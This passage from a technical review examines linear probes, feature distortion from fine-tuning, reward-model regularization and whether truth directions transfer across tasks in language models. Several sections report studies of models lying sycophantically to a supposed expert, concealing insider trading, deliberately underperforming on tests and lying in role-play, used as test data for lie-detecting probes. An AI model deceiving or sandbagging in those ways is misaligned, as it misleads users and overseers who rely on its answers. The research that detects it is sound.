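In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested what the layers below a network's output head still contain after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned networks on data with a known misleading cue, discarded the head, and fitted a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every combination of label and cue was equally common.

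In one of their tasks, Waterbirds, the model tells waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water. Another task uses photos of celebrities, where hair color correlates with gender. They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on two text tasks. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the cue is the mention of a group such as Christians or women. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and cue on which the model is least accurate.

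| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | New head on the tuned body | New head on the pretrained body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 88.7 |
| Hair color | 46.9 | 88.3 | 73.1 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 65.9 | 74.7 | not given |
| CivilComments, BERT | 55.6 | 70.1 | not given |

The new heads perform much better than the old ones, so the tuned bodies still contained the information and the old heads gave it too little weight. On the two image tasks, a new head also works better on the tuned body than on the pretrained one. Fine-tuning therefore, on balance, improved the features for these tasks.

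That is consistent with the image results of Kumar and colleagues, because the two studies used different kinds of target data. The worst group in Waterbirds shows familiar birds against familiar backgrounds, in a combination that is rare in training. The training inputs cover most of the relevant directions, so there is little room for distortion. Distortion is more plausible when the target inputs themselves are unfamiliar, such as photos after training on sketches. GENIES contains both kinds of shift.

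Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model on images in which background and bird type always matched, and the model still kept information about the birds. Its worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, but the same model reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. This network started from good pretrained features. In networks that started from random weights, a perfect and very simple cue could keep the network from learning a difficult feature. After training on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, a new head could tell cars from trucks only about as well as a head on a network trained on the digits alone (61%).

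The new heads also had an advantage over a probe trained on the source data, because label and cue were uncorrelated in their training data and fitting the labels therefore favored the right features. A new head fitted on the biased data could rely on the cue again. Balanced data don't guarantee that a new head will avoid the cue, either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

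### Reward models with regularized hidden states

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* comes closest to testing feature distortion in reward models. The researchers trained reward models on the same kind of preference pairs with a frozen body, with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and with fine-tuning meant to preserve the features. The base model was Gemma with 2 billion parameters. The target data were HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

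| Training pairs | Test | Frozen body | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Held-out pairs | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Held-out pairs | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Held-out pairs | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
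| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The frozen body beats ordinary fine-tuning only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs, where it leads by 3.7 points. The researchers attribute this lead to fine-tuning distorting the features, but the two methods are level on MT-Bench with the same training data, so the evidence here for distortion comes from one test. The head on the frozen body is also nonlinear, according to the paper's main description, so it is not quite a linear probe.

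More data helped the fine-tuned model on every test but hardly helped the frozen one, which gained less than two points on held-out pairs from fifty times as much data. This is consistent with the theorem, because a larger training set covers more directions, so fine-tuning leaves fewer features out of the update. But a larger set may also contain more exceptions to any cue, so the trend is consistent with either distortion or reliance on cues. The GENIES training sets have at most 650 examples each, well below the smallest size in the table.

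The regularized model keeps the original language-model head alongside the new reward head. Both read the same activations, and training minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the language-model head gives the preferred response $y^+$ a higher probability. For a prompt $x$, with $\pi$ for that probability, it is

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big).$$

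The usual settings were $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$. This loss rises when the activations can no longer predict text, so it makes fine-tuning less likely to overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

Regularization improved every result in the table, by up to 8.4 points. It may have done so by preserving features, but predicting the preferred responses also gives the model a second way to learn from the labels. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the preferred responses in $L_{\text{text}}$ with ordinary pretraining text unrelated to the preferences. With 400,000 pairs, the scores on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench were 79.2% and 74.3%, about the same as before. With 40,000 pairs, this version kept nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench but only half on HHH-Alignment. Preserving general features therefore seems to explain much of the benefit, though perhaps not all of it when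 data are scarce.

This supports the distortion explanation better than the frozen body's single win does. It also shows that freezing is not the best response to distortion, because the regularized model beat the frozen one in all nine rows, by 2 to 13 points.

### Fine-tuning draws on the same linear structure

In experiments with relabeled facts, Mehri and Schütze found a correlation of about 0.9 between a probe's success before fine-tuning and the model's success afterward, across 70 relations, in models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. If fine-tuning usually damaged the structure that probes read, this correlation should be weak.

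The probe read a 16-dimensional reduction of the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "Paris". The study used cross-validation on the fine-tuning subjects, without the held-out subjects, to choose the layer and measure the probe's accuracy. Each new label stands for exactly one original answer, so a probe fitted to the new labels would make equivalent predictions. The study therefore compares, in effect, a probe and a fully fine-tuned model trained on the same labels, and they succeed on the same relations.

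The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled jointly for how well the pretrained model could recall the facts, how many answers and subjects a relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in a large collection of pretraining text, so these simpler properties don't account for it. Recall alone was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74), so a model can recall a fact and still fail to use it. On the smallest model, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.93 when labels from 13 other categories replaced the animal names.

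The errors support the same conclusion. When a fine-tuned model gave a held-out subject the wrong label, the researchers translated the label back into the original answer and checked which explanations could account for it. They attributed 21.5% of the errors to the probe's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the wrong answers among subjects. For the pretrained model's three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

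These results make it less clear that a probe finds general structure that a fine-tuned model misses, though a correlation doesn't show which method is more accurate. They also don't rule out distortion in reward models. The held-out subjects belonged to the same relation as the training subjects, which is a much smaller shift than going from exam questions to sycophancy. And the models answered through their existing next-token output, so there was no new, random head to start the distortion.

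### When reshaping is a sign of poor features

In Kumar and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning makes good features worse because the head is poorly initialized. A model may also change its features heavily because the original ones didn't suit the task. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides evidence for this in small transformers.

They pretrained 278 models that differed only in random seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never gave the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

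The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 89%. Models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse (r = −0.40), as we would expect if fine-tuning distorted their features.

To test whether these changes caused the poor generalization, Yang and Park penalized changes to the activations at the fifth of six layers during fine-tuning. Most of the models that had generalized badly then failed to learn the task at all, whereas they should have generalized better if reshaping had ruined good features. Accuracy on the kind of question used in training now ranged from 10% to 86%. Under ordinary fine-tuning, these models had learned the task by reshaping features that didn't support it.

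Better features did improve accuracy. Yang and Park trained the fifth-layer activations of two models that generalized badly to match those of a model that generalized well. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training one model to match another's outputs left it at about 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, the researchers supplied the cities' true coordinates during pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates gave no improvement.

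A smaller test on a real language model is consistent with both effects. Yang and Park took the worst of ten versions of Pythia-160M and fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, then asked questions that combined two facts. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 22.2%. Holding the tenth layer's activations near their pretrained values raised this to 25.6%, and training them to match those of a better version raised it to 40.3%. Protecting the existing features therefore helped much less than providing better ones. Freezing the weights and training a probe would not solve this problem, because the probe would have to use the same poor features.

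## Whether one direction for truth or quality carries over between tasks

The shared-direction explanation requires the frozen model to have a direction for truth or quality that holds across tasks. Researchers look for one by fitting a probe on one task and testing it on others. Most of this work concerns factual truth. The evidence is good for a direction shared by many simple statements, mixed for question answering and calculation, and scarce for response quality.

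### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each dataset used to fit a probe and a column for each dataset used to test it. The diagonal cells give in-distribution results, and the others show transfer. Each cell is best compared with the diagonal cell in its column, which shows how well a probe fitted on the test task itself can do. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the test task's classes well but ranks them in reverse order.

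Some papers report the cosine similarity between two tasks' directions instead. A simple model connects the two measures. Suppose that activations scatter equally in all directions around the means of the true and false examples, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the mass-mean directions of tasks $A$ and $B$. A probe fitted on $A$ and tested on $B$ then has

$$\text{AUROC}_{A\to B}=\Phi\big(\cos\theta\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{B\to B})\big),$$

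where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Cosine between the directions | Transfer if the test task's own probe scores 0.99 | Transfer if it scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

A probe can therefore score well on an easy test task even when its direction is poorly aligned with that task's direction. A probe fitted on a hard task may do very well on an easy one, while a probe fitted on the easy task does poorly on the hard one, even though the angle between their directions is the same both ways. The formula is only a rough guide because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

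### Simple statements of fact

Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes transfer between datasets of simple statements, each with a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes fitted on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two kinds of statement share almost no wording, so the probes are unlikely to have relied on a cue in the wording.

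The probes might instead detect how predictable a statement is, since true statements are often more predictable. Negated statements help to rule this out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to tell likely from unlikely text. These probes worked on some of the true/false datasets but did worse than chance on others, especially where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. Predictability therefore can't explain why a probe works on datasets with positive correlations and on datasets with negative ones. A probe that detects what people commonly believe could still work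 on both, because the statements are all uncontroversial.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether fitting a probe could create a truth direction that the model doesn't have. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes for statements about animals had an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

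Probes fitted on simple statements generally did better than chance on exam questions, trivia, questions about a given passage, and summaries. On the exam questions, they even had a higher AUROC than probes fitted on exam questions. This comparison probably makes the transferred probes look better than they are, because the exam probes had only about 4,000 training examples for activations with 4,096 entries and could easily overfit.

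In a trivia test by Bao and colleagues, 55.3% of the model's sampled answers were correct. Among the 80.3% of answers that the probe classified as true, 64.1% were correct. By these figures, keeping only those answers removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones. With this level of transfer, the probe carries information about correctness but misses most errors.

A much larger transfer matrix for Llama-2-13B-chat covers about 1,500 probes, from eight fitting methods, ten layers and 18 datasets. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the achievable accuracy on other datasets, and the best recovered 92.8% on average. These percentages make the transfer look stronger than it is, because random guessing also recovers part of the achievable accuracy. If the achievable accuracy is 90%, guessing with 50% accuracy recovers 56% of it, and a probe needs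 only 72% accuracy to recover 80%. The datasets also clustered by the earlier papers they came from, so shared prompt formats may explain some of the transfer.

A language model could plausibly develop a general truth direction if true statements in its training text tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, because knowing whether the text so far is true then helps to predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text like this. The network first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. They report a matching pattern in pretrained language models. This mechanism would favor a direction shared by facts that appear together in text, but it gives less reason to expect the same direction for tasks that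 rarely appear together.

### Why a probe can reverse on negated statements

According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier, which was trained on affirmative statements, did not work on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative statements.

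Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. They approximate a statement's activation as

$$a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

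The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and $-1$ for both "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy". So $t_P$ indicates whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature of this kind and called it "close association".

In the following example, $\mu=(0,0)$, $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,2)$. The mass-mean direction is $(2,4)$ for the two affirmative statements alone and $(2,0)$ for all four.

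| Statement | Activation | Score, fitted on affirmative statements | Score, fitted on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe fitted on affirmative statements separates them perfectly and then ranks the negated ones in exactly the wrong order. Its direction is proportional to $t_G+t_P$, and true negated statements lie along $t_G-t_P$, so the sign of their score depends on

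$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2 .$$

The probe transfers correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, performs at chance if they are equally long, and reverses the ranking if $t_P$ is longer. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On topics left out of the fit, $t_G$ was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, while $t_P$ was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. For statements such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", only $t_G$ separated true from false.

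Their lie detector combines a statement's score along $t_G$ with its score along a direction that shows whether the statement is negated. The table compares the detector's accuracy, in percent, with that of ordinary logistic regression. Both were trained on affirmative and negated statements.

| Test data | Bürger and colleagues' detector | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | 93.9 | 94.5 |
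| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95 | 79 |

The role-play result is the most impressive because the probes were trained only on isolated statements. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who has a reason to hide termites from a buyer. But the first author sorted the model's 208 replies by hand, and the test includes only the 104 that were clearly lies or clearly honest. The drop to about 75% on joined statements suggests that even small changes in logical form affect how well the probes generalize.

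A probe trained on a single topic can reach high accuracy partly through features that work only for that topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities.

### How the layer changes the result

The relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers that followed, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

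Transfer changed across layers as the two-axis model predicts. In layers 4 to 10, probes fitted on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, but in the middle layers they transferred well. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-axis model describes a transitional stage in the language model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

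In-distribution accuracy does not reveal the reversal. At layer 4, the city probes were already almost perfect on affirmative statements, but they generally ranked false negated statements above true ones.

Bao and colleagues attribute success on negation to model capability. They fitted probes on affirmative statements for six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on its negated statements was above 0.5. The probes succeeded on no topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This threshold is very low, since 0.5 is chance, and the 8B model's mixed result may have more to do with the layer they probed than with capability. They probed that model at about layer 12, where the two directions are almost equally strong, so small differences between topics could determine whether the AUROC falls above or below 0.5.

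The information evidently survives negation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, by Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), nonlinear classifiers fitted directly on negated statements separated true from false as well as before. The failure comes from fitting on data in which truth and close association always agree.

### Training on many datasets

If a probe trained on a narrow dataset learns a general direction mixed with cues specific to that dataset, training on a wider range of tasks should help cancel the cues. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and also fine-tuned the whole model on the same data. They then tested both methods on eight datasets from three other kinds of task: answering questions from memory, summarizing, and completing a text. The table gives the average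 accuracy on the test datasets, in percent, for Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Training data | Logistic probe | Mass-mean probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
| The same, plus training data for the test datasets | 79.1 | 71.6 | 85.2 |

The probes fitted on TruthfulQA alone scored 82.3% and 77.1% on that dataset but were close to chance on other datasets. Probes fitted on the 41 datasets reached about 70%, while the same model scored 64.8% when asked whether each answer was correct. Variety in the data mattered far more than the amount, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. On Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe reached 77.1%.

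Some of this success might come from probes recognizing text written by GPT-4, because Liu and colleagues used it to write convincing false responses for many datasets that had only correct ones. But this can't be the main explanation for the mass-mean probe's success. Four of the test datasets are multiple-choice and come with their own wrong options, and the probe averaged 71.5% on those and 69.4% on the other four.

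These results are good evidence for some shared structure, though a single direction doesn't capture everything the model represents about these tasks. Adding training data for the test datasets raised the logistic probe's accuracy by another ten points. The best probes combined outputs from several attention heads across different layers and scored at least three points higher than probes on ordinary layer activations.

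Liu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did worse than the probe when both were trained on one task, as in the GENIES results, and much better when they were trained on many. Even with narrow training data, the probe doesn't always do better, as the TruthfulQA row shows. If a fine-tuned head fails because it fits dataset-specific cues, training data in which those cues disagree should help it, and here it gained 21 points from training on many tasks.

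Fine-tuning on varied data also strengthened the direction that the probe had found. Liu and colleagues applied the original probes, without refitting, to the fine-tuned model's activations. The logistic probe's score rose from 69.2% to 75.2%, and the mass-mean probe's score rose from 70.5% to 74.5%. Feature distortion would have lowered these scores, so it was not a serious problem with this training set.

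### Question answering, where the directions barely overlap

Other studies find little in common between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports large drops in performance on every task when the probe was trained on all the other tasks instead, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. In a more demanding test, the probe for one task had to be a weighted sum of the probes for six others. If the tasks shared a truth direction with some local noise, a suitable weighted sum should recover much of that direction, but it did about as badly as the probes trained on the other tasks. Activations clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was correct.

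*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares correctness directions for school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No two directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest absolute value was 0.10. School science and biology are similar subjects, so a general direction for correctness ought to have produced a higher cosine between their directions.

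Small cosines are hard to interpret. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$, so 0.10 looks like real overlap. But if the activations effectively vary in only 100 dimensions, the typical value is 0.1, and the same overlap could be chance. Estimation noise also lowers cosines, because each fitted direction includes random error from its own sample. The cosine between directions fitted on two halves of one dataset would be a useful baseline.

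These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, perhaps partly because the probes have to judge different things. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of a statement given to the model from the correctness of an answer the model has produced, and they class *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* as work on correctness. A model that gives a wrong answer often hasn't learned the right one, and then its activations can't indicate that the answer contradicts something the model has learned. A probe might instead detect signs of uncertainty or of a difficult question, which could easily differ between tasks.

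According to Haller and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that truth probes generally fail to transfer between datasets but may transfer between tasks that require similar skills.

### Calculations and unfamiliar wording

Poulis and colleagues tested how transfer changes when judging a statement takes more steps. Their factual tasks were all about the locations of cities, and ranged from simple statements to claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Their arithmetic tasks were equations with one, two or three operations. The table gives AUROCs at layer 25.

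| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Simple, negated and joined statements about cities | 0.96 |
| One-step arithmetic, with a question about correctness in the prompt | The same statements, with the question | 1.00 |
| Two-step arithmetic, with the question | The same statements, with the question | 0.96 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |
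| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |

The transfer from arithmetic to geography is strong evidence for a shared direction, since equations and statements about cities look nothing alike. But a probe fitted on two-step arithmetic transfers better to geography than to three-step arithmetic. The simple model predicts this uneven transfer, because true and false statements about cities lie far apart in the activations, while those about three-step sums hardly separate.

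The reason for the failure differs between the two hard tasks. With a question about correctness in the prompt, a probe fitted on three-step arithmetic scored only 0.59 on its own task, so a linear probe could find little there. A probe fitted on counting over five cities scored 0.82 on that task, so the model does represent the answer to some extent, but along a different direction from the one used for two cities. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can take a shortcut on the two-city task by checking each city separately instead of counting. The harder statements are also longer, which could contribute to the drop.

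The prompt also affects transfer. For the simple city statements, the direction fitted with the question about correctness was almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it. Asking the question generally improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, but not to the counting tasks. In GENIES, by contrast, asking about instruction-following lowered the probe's average score.

Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements remain separable in a model's activations when the wording is unfamiliar. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes on each altered version, so the results don't measure transfer. Separation generally weakened as the text became less predictable to the model, with all three methods and in all four model families. Translation reduced separation even though it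 did not make the text noticeably less predictable.

They conclude that the model's knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to the training text. Damage to the statements could explain part of the effect, since a typo in a name may keep the model from identifying which city the statement is about. The model's true-or-false answers also got worse. In either case, even a probe with the right direction can fail on unusual inputs because the activations no longer contain a clear signal.

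### Response quality and instruction-following

Reward models have to score responses on more than truth, and there is little evidence for a general direction for quality or instruction-following. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude compliance from their definition of truth. In their example, "Paris is in Egypt" follows an instruction to answer incorrectly but is still false. Bao and colleagues list instruction-following among the tasks they did not test. Liu and colleagues include summaries and text written from structured data, but label only whether the content is correct.

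GENIES is the nearest thing to a transfer test for instruction-following, but on most of its extreme shifts, following the instruction means giving a correct answer. A truth direction could therefore explain the probe's success on those shifts. When the instruction asked for a wrong answer, the probe usually still chose the correct one.

The algebra of negation applies here too. Let $q$ be $+1$ if the instruction asks for a correct answer and $-1$ if it asks for a wrong one. The product $\tau q$ is then $+1$ whenever the response follows the instruction. If the activations contain a truth direction $t_T$ and a separate direction $t_C$ for compliance,

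$$a=\mu+\tau\,t_T+\tau q\,t_C .$$

A mass-mean probe fitted only on ordinary instructions learns the sum of the truth and compliance vectors, $t_T+t_C$. On requests for wrong answers, it ranks the compliant response higher only if $t_C$ is longer than $t_T$. The GENIES result suggests that truth dominates in the attention heads the probe used, but there may also be no compliance direction.

Training data with equal numbers of both kinds of instruction would cancel $t_T$ and leave $t_C$. If a probe fitted on such data from one task also worked on other tasks, that would be much better evidence for an instruction-following direction than high accuracy on ordinary requests.

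Evidence for a broader quality direction is no stronger. Li and colleagues' probe could barely fit ordinary preference pairs. Their probes did much better with edited captions, but the edits make a caption false, so the probes may again have learned a direction for correctness. Quality also includes relevance, clarity and completeness, which can conflict. A probe fitted on overall preferences will learn a weighted mixture of these, which may suit one task but not another.

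## Directions of different generality, and whether the model uses them

The shared-direction explanation requires that the model has a general truth direction and that a probe fitted on one dataset can find it. These are separate claims, because a probe that fails on an unfamiliar task may have missed a general direction that exists. The explanation doesn't require the model to use the direction when producing its answers, and a probe may succeed with a direction that the model doesn't use. Whether the model uses the direction matters mainly for steering, in which researchers try to change a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations.

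Ying and colleagues tested all three claims. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has many truth directions. Some separate true from false in every domain, and others only in a few related domains or a single one. A probe fitted on one domain would pick up a mixture of these directions.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The five kinds of truth are definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethics. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for the first four, with varied false versions, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand.

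In the sycophantic lying examples, Llama-3.3-70B first answered exam questions in science and mathematics. It then answered each question again after an introduction from a supposed expert, such as a physics professor, who suggested an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, the response counted as a lie. In the honest cases, the expert suggested the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

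In the other kind of lying, called expectation-inverted, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so true ones count as lies in the dataset.

The probes used logistic regression on activations from layer 33, averaged over the response. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and the probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's domains. They scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. They worked on some of three earlier honesty benchmarks, in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms on a test, or lies while playing a role. A probe fitted on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

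The results on the expectation-inverted dataset suggest that this last probe tracks something other than factual truth. The labels in that dataset are the reverse of truth, so a probe that tracked only truth would score near 0 there. A probe fitted on that dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, so it partly tracks truth with the sign reversed. To score well on all the datasets, a direction has to rank true statements above false ones normally and below them after the dishonesty prompt, which fits honesty, as these datasets define it, better than truth.

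### What transfer does and doesn't show

Suppose activations have one coordinate for general truth and one for a narrower feature. In each domain below, the false example's coordinates are the negatives of the true example's, so its score has the opposite sign.

| Domain | Activation of a true example | Score with the probe fitted on A, (1, 2) | Score with the general direction, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
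| A | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |

The probe fitted on A ranks B perfectly and C in reverse. The direction (1, 0) works in all three domains, so the failure on C doesn't show that a general direction is missing. The probe gives the narrower feature twice as much weight as the general one, which does no harm in B because the narrower feature doesn't vary there. A probe can therefore succeed on B without having isolated the general direction. As with affirmative and negated statements, a mass-mean probe fitted on all three domains would cancel the narrower feature.

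But a probe can also succeed on every domain it was fitted on when the domains share no direction. Suppose true examples lie at (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another, with false examples at (-1, 0) and (0, -1). A probe fitted on either domain alone is at chance on the other, but the sum of the two directions, (1, 1), separates true from false perfectly in both. A probe using that sum would still be at chance in a third domain where true and false examples differ only along an axis perpendicular to the first two.

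The joint probe's success is therefore limited evidence for a task-general direction, because such a direction must also work on tasks outside the fitting data. A better test would be to fit the probe on all domains but one and evaluate it on the one left out. Liu and colleagues' probes, fitted on 41 datasets, reached about 70% accuracy on new kinds of task. This is better evidence that some general structure exists, but it also suggests that the structure is weaker than Ying and colleagues' joint results might imply.

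### Comparing directions by the scores they give

The plain cosine between two probes treats all dimensions of the activations equally, including the many in which the data hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight it by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the target data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}.$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

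For example, take the probes $u=(1,3)$ and $v=(1,-3)$, and suppose the target data have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The plain cosine is $(1-9)/10=-0.8$, which suggests that the probes give nearly opposite scores. The weighted cosine is

$$\frac{100-0.09}{100+0.09}\approx 0.998,$$

because the second coordinate barely affects either score. If we reverse $v$, the plain cosine becomes 0.8 and the weighted one −0.998, so two probes can also look similar and rank the data in opposite orders.

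Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine between the source probe and a probe fitted on the target data explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2=0.98$). The plain cosine explained 56% and was near zero for most pairs, even though the probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Small plain cosines between truth directions, such as those between exam subjects, are therefore weak evidence that the directions are unrelated. This does not affect the results of studies that measured poor transfer directly.

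Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain the close fit and replicate it on three models and 24 datasets, with $R^2$ above 0.93 in every condition. They assume balanced classes and normally distributed scores within each class. If the target probe separates its own classes very well, their formulas imply

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,c}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right),$$

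where $c$ is the weighted cosine and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. Values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 for $c$ correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56, 0.79 and 0.97, which is close to a straight line.

This fit is partly expected, because a target probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives scores that nearly copy the labels. The weighted cosine then measures how well the source probe's scores correlate with the labels, and AUROC measures much the same thing. Computing the cosine also requires labeled target data, so it can't be used to predict transfer to a task without labels. When the target probe was a mass-mean direction, the $R^2$ fell to 0.79.

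### Removing the shared directions first

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure. The first stage finds and removes what the domains share:

1. Fit a probe on all the domains together and scale its direction to a unit vector $v$.
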